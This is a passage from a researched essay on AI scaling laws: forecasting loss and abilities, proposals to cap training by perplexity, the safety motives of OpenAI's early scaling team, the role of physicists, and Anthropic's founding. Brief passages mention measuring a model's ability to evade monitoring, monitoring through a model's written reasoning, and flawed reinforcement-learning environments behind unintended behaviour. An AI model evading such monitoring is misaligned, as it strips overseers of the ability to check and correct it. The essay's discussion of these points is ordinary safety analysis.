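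Researchers have also extended the laws from loss to abilities. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared the benchmark scores of 77 public models and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation. Within each family of models, the main factor rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a series of actions. They also found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-shaped curves. The 2020 study had raised the concern that smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes, and these results make that less of an obstacle to forecasting.

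A newer dispute is whether better designs can change the exponent. The usual view has been that they leave it unchanged and save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report savings that increase with scale. They added layers to their models partway through training, and needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard transformer at about 1 PF-day and 1.8 times less at 14 PF-days. Their largest model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of its compute. Most of that gain must come from other improvements since 2020, because the new design accounts for only a factor of 1.8. The projected saving of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ operations is an extrapolation of nearly four orders of magnitude.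 If it holds, Sharma and Kaplan would have to explain it by a change in the dimension of the manifold, because that is the only way a network's design affects the exponent in their theory.

Theorists have made more progress on the split between size and data than on the exponent of the loss. Porian and colleagues cite two studies that derive equal growth mathematically in simplified networks. For the loss, Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, derive an exponent for data from how the variation in the data is spread across different directions:

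exponent = 2s / (2s + 1/β)

Here s measures how smooth the function to be learned is, and β, which must be greater than 1, measures how quickly the variation falls off from one direction to the next. Matching the 2020 exponent of 0.095 for data would require s to be below about 0.05, which means an extremely rough function. The paper's stated assumption about β is also inconsistent with its result, because as printed, a larger β makes the variation fall off more slowly. For transformers, Bi and Calhoun assume that the variation falls off as a power law and do not measure it in a trained language model.

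## Why a safety team studied scaling

The OpenAI researchers who measured how far a model's loss will fall came from the safety team, even though knowing this does not by itself make a model safe. In the conversation that Anthropic later published, its founders gave two reasons for the work. They thought forecasts of AI progress would help persuade others to take safety seriously, and they needed better language models before they could use RLHF to teach a model what people value. They gave these reasons years later, after the work had made them well known, so both are worth checking against what they said and wrote at the time.

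### Models worth giving feedback to

In 2017, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from comparisons between short examples of behaviour. But a program needs language to learn much about honesty or fairness, and it has to handle language fairly well before feedback helps. If a model responds to a moral dilemma with two garbled paragraphs, a person has little reason to prefer either, so the choice teaches the model almost nothing.

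One founder recalled that language models had not been smart enough for RLHF, and called this "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Another recalled a worry at the time that AI might become very powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate with people. A model trained on human writing would have to learn much of what people leave unsaid.

Amodei gave much the same reason in 2019, when he told the journalist Karen Hao, whose book on OpenAI appeared in 2025, that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. By Hao's account, this was why he began working with Radford, whose first GPT model was too limited for the purpose. The founders therefore did not invent the RLHF reason afterwards, but calling it "the whole reason" is probably too strong. Hao also reports that GPT-2 led Amodei to think larger language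 models might be the fastest route to artificial general intelligence, and that he wanted GPT-3 to be as large as possible to extend OpenAI's lead.

### The forecasts of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published in May 2018, found that the computing used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing nearly elevenfold a year. In the December 2018 post on the gradient noise scale, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei attributed this growth to developers' willingness to spend more and their ability to split training across more machines. They considered the second factor harder to predict and offered their batch-size results as a step towards predicting it. Since harder tasks and more capable models could use larger batches, they expected compute to keep growing fast.

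They concluded that if compute kept growing, and for reasons that researchers could predict, AI capabilities might increase rapidly within a few years, which made research on safe and responsible use urgent. They said a central challenge for AI policy was to work out how to use such measurements to predict what future systems would be like.

The post's reasoning is close to the forecasting reason that the founders gave later, and it appeared 13 months before the first scaling-law paper. The post doesn't mention RLHF. It also doesn't mention any hope that forecasts would get people to listen to safety researchers, so the only evidence for that motive is what the founders said later.

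The closing passage also contains the basis for a later objection. The three authors described larger batches as "a key driver for the continued fast exponential growth in training compute". Their method helped people foresee that growth but also helped developers achieve it.

### GPT-2 and a change of policy

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and the model's abilities changed how the laboratory released its work. One of Anthropic's founders recalled sitting in an airport in England, using the model to write fake news articles, and messaging Amodei that it worked and might have huge policy implications. Amodei replied "Yes," as the founder remembered it. OpenAI had made a point of sharing its research, but it held back the full model for about nine months because of the risk of misuse. Outsiders could still try to build their own version from what OpenAI had published.

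The founders remember the GPT-2 release as a slightly strange, safety-oriented project that brought several of them together. It is less encouraging as evidence that a model's abilities can be forecast, because one founder discovered that GPT-2 could write passable fake news by trying the trained model in an airport.

Hao reports that, despite GPT-2's dangers, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, and Sam Altman agreed. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. Some colleagues doubted that this would work, and some argued that scaling up gradually would be more scientific and predictable.

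### Did the work hasten the risk?

Critics argue that Anthropic's founders, in trying to forecast a danger, brought it closer. Before 2020, spending a hundred times more on a language model was a gamble, because nobody knew how much better the model would be. The scaling laws made it more like an ordinary investment, because a laboratory could now estimate the improvement in advance. OpenAI's researchers published the formulas along with a rule for dividing the budget, then used GPT-3 to show that a model scaled up this way could do useful things. This gave competitors good reason to spend more. If AI advances faster and safety research does not speed up, researchers have less time to finish that research before dangerous systems arrive.

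On this view, the RLHF reason makes matters worse, because RLHF also turned language models into products. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 that set off a commercial race at the end of 2022.

Hao's reporting supports part of the argument. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who had come from OpenAI's safety group, circulated a memo in favour of scaling language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and the laboratory put more resources into them because of GPT-3. At Google, the head of research urged his division to pool its computing for one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't act until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, but their leaders weren't interested. Chinese companies added language models to their existing research without reorganising around them. GPT-3 thus excited researchers at several companies, but few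 of the companies changed their budgets until ChatGPT appeared. Hao's evidence concerns GPT-3 more than the formulas. However, the giant models of 2021 had more parameters than GPT-3 and no more training text, which fits the idea that other laboratories were following OpenAI's recipe.

The founders' circle expected that somebody else would soon have done the same work. This is plausible for the formulas, since Amodei had noticed smooth trends at Baidu years earlier, and Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had studied the effects of model size before the 2020 paper. It is less plausible for a model as expensive as GPT-3. Google had invented the transformer and had the money, but it held back. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars without clearly explaining what it was building and what it was for. Critics guess that OpenAI brought a product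 like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

Amodei himself argued for speed on the grounds that a laboratory with a long lead could take the time to make its models safe before releasing them. The plan depended on competitors not following and on OpenAI holding its models back. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, the year it finished training the model.

Christiano has since defended rapid scaling with an argument about "hardware overhang". If developers had left large models alone for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper, the first to try could have scaled up enormously in one jump, and society would have had little time to adapt. Scaling early spreads the change over more years. Christiano guessed that this benefit was larger than everything the safety community would have achieved directly if AI progress had been slower. But the argument assumes that chips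 would have improved at much the same rate without demand from AI. Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia made more chips to meet that demand, so some of the hardware exists only because developers scaled up early. Anyone racing for commercial reasons could use the same defence.

The founders' second reason answers the objection better than their first. To try RLHF on a capable language model, OpenAI had to build one, but it did not have to tell competitors how. Convincing outsiders that AI was advancing quickly did require publishing something, though a few results might have been enough without the rule for allocating a compute budget. Anthropic came close to conceding the objection in March 2023, when it wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities.

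### From loss to abilities

To serve as a warning, a forecast has to include a rough date when models will be able to do something dangerous. OpenAI's research covered two steps of such a forecast. *AI and Compute* related the date to compute, and the 2020 study related compute to loss. Under the 2020 law, elevenfold annual growth in compute would lower the best language model's loss by about 11 per cent a year.

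The first step, extrapolating the growth in compute, proved unreliable. If compute had doubled every 3.5 months, it would have grown about 140,000-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies that it grew about 1,600-fold, doubling roughly every six months. This comparison uses only two models, but choosing different ones would not close so wide a gap. Predicting loss from compute proved much more reliable, as GPT-3 showed.

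The last step, from loss to abilities, is the hardest, and Amodei has said that specific abilities are much harder to predict than the loss. One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that the answers to sums make up one token in 10,000. If the probability a model gives the right digit rises from 0.1 to 0.99, the model goes from very poor at arithmetic to nearly perfect. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0002. In the 2020 study, repeating a run with a different random start changed the loss by 100 times as much.

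Forecasts work better for abilities that researchers already know how to test, as long as weaker models show some progress. Ruan and colleagues used such progress to predict GPT-4's performance on tasks that take a series of actions. But safety researchers also need to know about abilities that nobody has thought to test. The scaling laws gave the safety team reason to expect that language models would keep improving, and a rough idea of how much computing power each improvement would take. This was a good reason to begin safety research early, but it didn't show which dangers the research should guard against.

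### Perplexity as a speed limit

Anthropic eventually used measurements of progress as a basis for safety rules. One founder recalled discussing with Christiano in late 2022 whether to pause scaling at some point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. They came to prefer a series of thresholds, each with tests of the model and stricter safety measures.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use the loss itself to set such limits. In 2018 he was on the Dota team, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei thanked for contributing to their batch-size research. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally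 likely tokens.

Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a common measure of general intelligence. He expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes him as writing that he did not know what these abilities would be and that OpenAI might not be testing for them. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

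Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code held out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line in January 2026 would therefore have badly underestimated the fall that followed.

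The 2020 formulas relate loss to compute, not to the date, so this break doesn't contradict them. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be the proper test of the formulas. Part of the acceleration may also come from how it was measured. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that recent models train with more emphasis on code.

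Abilities did not change in step with the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses though they were released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after the prediction stage and from having models reason at length before answering. Mowshowitz also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

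Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

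The first is that the loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's own models and Anthropic's combined capability score, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
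| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributed much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on a capability index from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range of roughly a quarter to two-thirds. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold.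 Under a cap, developers would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving models, so progress might slow by less than he estimated.

Kaplan's second objection was that developers could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker, and so escape the limit while giving up almost nothing. Ivanov gave an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can be as capable as its makers want. Davidmanheim agreed that developers could easily worsen the score on purpose, but thought most other measures would be even easier to game.

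Companies' losses can also differ without any cheating, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its average loss is 0.69, though it has predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would reach a simple limit on loss per token sooner. An easy fix is to divide the total loss by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens.

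Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and had evidence that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents.

Some critics would prefer to cap compute. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objected that under a limit on models, companies would keep developing better training methods and then advance suddenly when the limit was lifted or broken. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. A compute cap would therefore have to be very low, or fall over time, to restrain developers who are becoming this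 much more efficient. Kaplan still thought compute might be the most important resource in AI research.

He proposed tracking the loss along with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measurements could complement a proposal by Amodei that companies wait for a period after training a new model before using their most advanced internal models to develop stronger ones. Developers can measure the three added quantities only on models they have already trained, so they are more useful for deciding whether to go further than for the early warning the safety team wanted in 2018.

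## What physics training contributed

The physicists from OpenAI's safety team have given several reasons why their background suited them to AI research. Amodei values physicists mainly for being talented and new to the field, while Kaplan credits a habit of asking simple questions. Dan Roberts, a physicist who joined OpenAI later, thinks the methods of physics suit the study of AI. Nearly all the evidence for these explanations is testimony from people who succeeded in the field.

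### Talented newcomers

In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), the investor Anjney Midha asked Amodei why he had leaned towards physicists. Amodei answered that fields differ in how much a newcomer has to learn. In biology, he said, there is so much to know that someone with six months' experience is very unlikely to do groundbreaking work. AI is young and moves fast, so talented generalists can often outperform people with long experience, and prior knowledge may even hold a person back. He described physicists as "at least one pool of people" with raw talent and little experience of AI.

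On this argument, a physics degree shows that a person is good at mathematics and learns quickly, and their knowledge of subjects such as black holes is irrelevant. A mathematics degree might be equally good evidence. Amodei said that he and his colleagues thought of physicists because several of them were physicists themselves.

Amodei also said that hiring physicists had worked and that "we have statistics on it", but he neither gave nor cited any figures, and did not say whom the physicists had outperformed. In 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said only that theoretical physicists "can learn things really fast". The comparison group matters because a company may be pickier about one group than another. Suppose a company hires the best 5 per cent of the physicists who apply and the best 20 per cent of the computer scientists. If the two groups of applicants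 are equally able, the physicists it hires will do better on average even if their training adds nothing.

Research on generalists in fast-moving fields tends to contradict Amodei. In *The Pace of Change and Creative Performance*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili studied theoretical mathematicians around the collapse of the Soviet Union, which made a large amount of new knowledge available. Generalists did best where the pace of change was slower, and specialists gained the advantage when it increased. But Amodei had a somewhat different situation in mind. Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Creating Fast and Slow* that a generalist, in this research, is someone who knows a little about many topics. The people in the study were all mathematicians already, whereas a string theorist who moves into AI is a specialist in something else.

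The best example Amodei gives has little to do with physics. At Baidu he looked at a speech-recognition network with, say, 30 million parameters and wondered what would happen with 50 million. He told Fridman that this was "simple and stupid", and that anyone could have done it if told that it was important. He thought he was no better than his colleagues at programming or coming up with research ideas, and in some ways worse. By his account, his contribution at Baidu was a willingness to try something that experts considered naive.

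### Simple questions, precise answers

Kaplan gives his training more credit. In the Y Combinator talk, he said that physicists learn to look at the big picture and "ask really dumb things". In the 2010s people kept saying that big data was important, so he asked how big the data should be and how much it helped. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he asked whether they were sure it wasn't a power law or quadratic.

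He thought a precise answer was useful because it tells researchers what they have to beat. He called a better slope the "holy grail". Suppose that one laboratory's loss falls with compute as C^(−0.05) and a rival's as C^(−0.06), and that they start with the same compute and the same loss. Once both have increased their compute 10,000-fold, the first laboratory needs 6.3 times as much compute as the rival to match its loss. After a further 10,000-fold increase, it needs 40 times as much. An improvement that only shifts the line down saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Researchers cannot tell the two kinds of improvement apart without knowing the trend.

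Kaplan also uses scaling laws to diagnose problems in training. When a model falls short of the trend, he first suspects a mistake, such as a badly designed network or numbers stored with too little precision. He said that over about five years, scaling had often seemed to fail because of mistakes like these.

Kaplan limited his claim for physics, saying his work "wasn't necessarily literally applying quantum field theory to AI". When the interviewer asked about symmetry and renormalisation, a method for relating a system's behaviour at different scales, he gave the more modest example of approximations that treat a network's matrices as very large, which mathematicians also use. He considered interpretability, the study of how a trained model works inside, much more like biology or neuroscience. Researchers try to identify the features of an artificial brain, with the advantage that they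 can measure every neuron in it. Kaplan's claim therefore applies best to totals and trends, such as loss and compute, and much less to a model's inner workings.

His method can produce a trend that is precise but wrong, because finding the exact form of a curve does not reveal errors in the data points. The 2020 rule for dividing compute, for example, had a precise exponent that later studies corrected.

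Amodei has used physics more loosely to suggest why the curves are so smooth. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he compared language to 1/f noise, electrical fluctuations whose strength is inversely proportional to their frequency. (He attributed 1/f noise to heat in resistors, but that produces thermal noise, a separate effect that is about equally strong at all ordinary frequencies.) Language has a few very common patterns, such as the word "the", and a long tail of rarer and more complicated ones. A small network learns only the common patterns, and a larger one also learns some of the rarer ones.

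A short calculation shows how this could produce a scaling law. Suppose that the kth most common pattern adds an amount proportional to 1/k^1.076 to the loss until a model learns it, and that a model with N parameters has learned the N most common patterns. Adding up the rest gives a loss proportional to 1/N^0.076, which is the 2020 law for model size. The patterns would then follow a distribution very close to 1/k, as Amodei's comparison suggests. But the comparison doesn't explain why the power should be 1.076 and not 1.5, which would make the loss fall far faster. Amodei called the idea "pure speculation" and said that some of his colleagues knew much more physics than he did.

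### Ambition

AI has gone through "winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed after researchers apparently promised too much. In Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023), Kaplan called the field "very traumatized" by this history. He said AI researchers avoided ambitious claims because they feared people would accuse them of crying wolf. As a physicist, he had no such memories and could look at the trends with fresh eyes.

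In the Anthropic conversation, a founder with a physics background said that the AI field discouraged researchers from believing AI could become powerful. This also affected safety, because researchers had to believe that before they could worry about it. The founders saw it as an advantage that physicists are "very arrogant" and constantly talk about grand schemes. One of them thought the field's caution lasted until about 2022.

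The account of the mood in AI is plausible, but some non-physicists did not share it either. Amodei told Fridman that Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, may have been the first to believe in scaling, and also named Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Both had made their careers in AI. A former journalist who co-founded Anthropic recalled plotting the progress of image classifiers in 2014 and trying to publish stories about it. He said people thought he was "completely mad". Kaplan, though a physicist, at first doubted AI because of its history.

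The founders' historical comparison also counts against a simple link between physics and boldness. They said that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi resisted the idea of an atomic bomb because it seemed crazy, while two other physicists, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller, took it seriously because they were worried about the risks.

It is also possible that ambition brought these physicists to AI. Someone who leaves an established career for an unfashionable idea is presumably bolder than the colleagues who stay, in physics or any other field.

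### Theory and experiment

Roberts earned his doctorate at MIT, did postdoctoral research in Princeton, and co-wrote a book that applies methods from physics to deep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, he agreed with all three of an interviewer's suggested explanations for why so many physicists worked on AI: coincidence, herd behaviour, and physicists being well suited to it.

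Roberts attributed physicists' suitability for deep learning to the way they go back and forth between theory and experiment. They start from an intuition, turn it into a simple model, test the model, and revise it. Deep learning suits this approach because researchers can run many experiments quickly and much of the mathematics is familiar to physicists. Roberts contrasted this approach with the usual methods of theoretical computer science, and also distinguished being a scientist from being "an awesome engineer".

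He goes further than Kaplan on what physics might explain. Like the 2020 team, he compares neural networks to gases. He thinks researchers might derive a network's overall behaviour from its individual weights, because averages over many parts are often simple. He acknowledges that large language models would not follow this pattern exactly. Kaplan's view that interpretability resembles biology is more cautious, and so far it has more support, since the scaling laws still lack the theory that the 2020 team hoped for.

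The OpenAI group's early papers show the back-and-forth between theory and experiment that Roberts describes. McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory of the noise scale on eight tasks, and Sharma and Kaplan reported that their theory of the exponent failed for language. These papers are good evidence that the group worked like physicists, though computer scientists also test theories with experiments.

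Physics covers at least two different kinds of training. Theorists learn to look for the form of an equation and check it in extreme cases. Kaplan and McCandlish did this in 2020 when they required their formula for model size and data to reduce to a simpler law as either became unlimited. Experimentalists learn to ask how much a result varies when they repeat it, whether the apparatus distorts it, and what to hold fixed while they change something else. These skills are also needed for large training runs, because a laboratory can rarely afford to repeat one.

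At OpenAI, Henighan mostly ran experiments and maintained the code for them. He could have learned these skills in his earlier job as a machine-learning engineer rather than from physics. The group also did not divide its work strictly by training. Kaplan, a theorist, ran the mathematics experiments himself.

Amodei, who helped build a sensor to record signals from the retina, has the best-documented experimental background of the four. His account of his time at Baidu shows little of that background. He told Fridman that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and that he and his colleagues had only an informal sense that bigger models did better. The 2020 study credits him with guidance but not with any of the measurements.

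The main faults in that study, the incomplete count of compute and the overlong warm-up, were the kind that experimentalists worry about. Two theorists led the work, but one study is too little evidence to show that experimentalists would have done better. Kaplan and colleagues also took some experimental care, checking how much the loss varied between repeated runs.

### The Baidu study

Two years before the OpenAI paper, a team at Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, including at least two computer-systems specialists, found scaling laws. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured how error falls as the amount of training data grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.

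They divided each dataset into portions, each about twice as large as the last, so that the largest was a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. For every portion, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on separate data. They often searched over batch sizes and learning rates too, and sometimes repeated training with different random starts. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time in total.

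The error followed a power law in every case, over at least part of the range:

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Reduction from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting words | Loss | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting characters | Loss | 0.094 | 19% |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 51% |
| Recognising speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% |

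Hestness and colleagues also asked Kaplan's question about slopes. Two different types of network for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent, and so did two types for speech. Better designs moved the line down without making it steeper. In a passage on "beating the power-law", they wrote that they had not yet found anything that changed the exponent, and that changing it would bring immense gains, especially for language. They found it curious that a Google team had described accuracy as rising with the logarithm of the data.

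The study's measurements partly contradicted earlier physics-style theory. In the early 1990s Shun-ichi Amari and others had used statistical mechanics to predict that error should fall as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.5, 1 or 2. For translation, the Baidu team matched the theory's assumptions as closely as it could by keeping the model's size fixed, using the same measure of error, and taking the median over several runs. Error did follow a power law, but the exponents were 0.36 and 0.30, still well below 0.5.

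The careers of two of the nine authors are on record. Joel Hestness has a doctorate in computer architecture, the design of processors and memory, according to O'Reilly's *Joel Hestness* (2018). He writes on his own page that his doctoral research concerned memory synchronisation and coordinating different kinds of processor. Greg Diamos, the engineer who had urged Baidu to hire Amodei, wrote a compiler for his doctorate and later helped design a graphics chip at Nvidia, according to O'Reilly's *Greg Diamos* (2018).

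Because of that connection, the study was not entirely independent of the physicists. Hestness and colleagues cited the paper on Deep Speech 2, a speech system Amodei had worked on at Baidu, for an earlier power-law trend in which the errors of a fixed 68-million-parameter model fell steadily as the training data grew. Amodei may therefore have helped spread the idea at Baidu. Even so, Hestness and Diamos were among those who measured the trend carefully across four fields, and neither earned a doctorate in physics.

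People have since claimed the discovery of scaling laws for both Baidu and OpenAI. According to MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, Diamos "discovered Scaling Laws" at Baidu two years before OpenAI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei described his OpenAI group as "among the first to recognize" them in 2019 and 2020. *Scaling Laws Literature Review* suggests that modern study of scaling laws began with the Baidu paper. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues' *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which came out four months before OpenAI's study, lists three more papers from 2015 to 2018 that reported power laws in the amount of data.

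The OpenAI group added a good deal by joining model size, data and compute in one set of laws and acting on those laws to build GPT-3. If physics training made a difference, it more likely motivated the group to combine these factors and act on the results than helped it notice the power law.

### Friends, computers and code

The presence of so many physicists also has simpler explanations, including friendship. Amodei's oldest friends were physicists, so the number of physicists may partly reflect who he knew, not just what physics training contributes to AI.

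OpenAI also had more computing power. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu wrote that compute had limited their work on the largest datasets. If their processors each performed ten trillion operations a second, a rough figure for the time, 50 years of processor time comes to about 180 PF-days. Training GPT-3 alone took 20 times as much. The Baidu team could not have tested its laws at that scale, even with more training in physics.

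Finding a scaling law did not require much compute. In the Y Combinator talk, Kaplan described how Andy Jones, a researcher working alone with perhaps a single graphics processor, studied programs that play the board game Hex. Jones had too little compute to study Go, so he chose a simpler game, and found that playing strength rose in straight lines as he used more compute. Kaplan considered noticing such simple trends a skill in itself, and thought others in the field had paid them too little attention.

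Good code mattered at least as much as the physicists' ideas, and the 2020 study relied on other people to write it. Amodei told Fridman that he could name a hundred people at Anthropic who were better than him at finding bugs or writing low-level code for graphics processors. Midha recalled in his conversation with Amodei that even the early hiring plan was to put enough physicists "and a few infrastructure engineers" in the same room.

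The supply of physicists matters as well, because a laboratory that draws many able applicants from one field will have many successful people from that field, whatever they learned there. Roberts told Sequoia Capital that physicists who left academia used to go into quantitative finance and later into data science, before machine learning became the exciting choice. He also mentioned a half-serious worry among theoretical physicists that AI will soon answer their questions anyway, so working on AI is the fastest way to get the answers.

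Finally, the people who get asked about their training are the successful ones. *The 2027-2034 Vision for Nuclear Physics in Canada* (2026), a plan for the country's research in the field, includes testimonials from physicists who went into AI. Melissa Valdez says particle physics taught her to handle ill-defined problems and massive datasets. Jing-An Sun, an intern at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says physics was helpful in understanding diffusion models, a type of generative AI with roots in physics. Both may well be right. But people who are doing well are the natural choice for a plan of this kind, and it doesn't compare them with physicists who tried AI and gave up, or with people who learned the same skills elsewhere.

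### Separating training from selection

The OpenAI Fellows programme came closest to a fair test of whether physics training helped, because it gave people from different fields the same time, the same pay and similar supervision. OpenAI reported that all twelve members of the first two cohorts did well, but it was praising its own programme, and twelve people are too few to show a modest advantage for physicists. Still, the results suggest that choosing able, motivated people mattered more than choosing physicists.

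A proper test would follow people who were equally able before they chose a subject. Researchers could look for students admitted to doctoral programmes in both physics and computer science, and track them for 20 years. Among those who later moved into machine learning, they would compare people who started in the same year with similar compute and colleagues, including any who gave up. If those who had chosen physics did better work, as rated by judges who didn't know their backgrounds, the training would deserve some of the credit. If the two groups did equally well, selection would explain the physicists' apparent advantage.

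Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, but economists and management researchers have developed some of the methods for it. In *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, Nagle and Teodoridis (2020) matched researchers by ability and compared those with broader and narrower experience. They used the sudden, unexpected adoption of Microsoft's Kinect motion sensor as a research tool as a natural experiment. The sudden success of deep learning in 2012 might serve the same purpose in a study of physicists.

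Some of the data already exist. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) links people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 1980 and 2019 to their later publications and patents. The paper is about emigration, but similar records could show which physicists began publishing on machine learning and how often other researchers cited them. These records would not cover unpublished work inside companies. Anthropic's hiring records could help fill that gap if they included rejected applicants and former employees.

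## Physicists among Anthropic's founders and early staff

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, then its vice-president of research, was leaving to start a project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". They had told the company that the project would probably focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI, by contrast, was moving towards products. It had launched its first commercial product that year, and the same announcement put Mira Murati in charge of research, products and partnerships together.

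All four physicists in the scaling group left for the new company, Anthropic. Of the six other people who had worked on the 2020 scaling-law study, only Brown went with them. Radford and Gray stayed, so OpenAI lost the people who had led the measurements but kept much of the expertise in data and fast code that the measurements relied on. Olah, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, a former journalist who had worked on policy, also left. Hernandez, who had led the study of transfer from English to Python, was at Anthropic by the end of 2021. Christiano left OpenAI soon after Dario Amodei but did not join Anthropic.

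### Reasons for leaving

Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. In the Anthropic conversation, they also linked their departure to their own results. One said GPT-3 and the scaling laws had let them "see it in front of us in 2020", and that they felt they had to act together soon or lose the chance to change anything.

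Kaplan, a physics professor, said in the same conversation that he had become convinced AI's impact was rising very steeply, and that the work needed too much capital for him to continue it in that job. He wanted to build an institution with people he trusted. He also recalled that in graduate school one of the others, apparently Amodei, had planned a scheme for doing science for the public good, with a name like "Project Vannevar".

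Another founder resisted for a long time, doubting that more AI laboratories would make the world better off and arguing for a nonprofit that did only safety research. Cost settled the argument, because the group believed its own scaling laws, which implied that the most capable models would be expensive to study.

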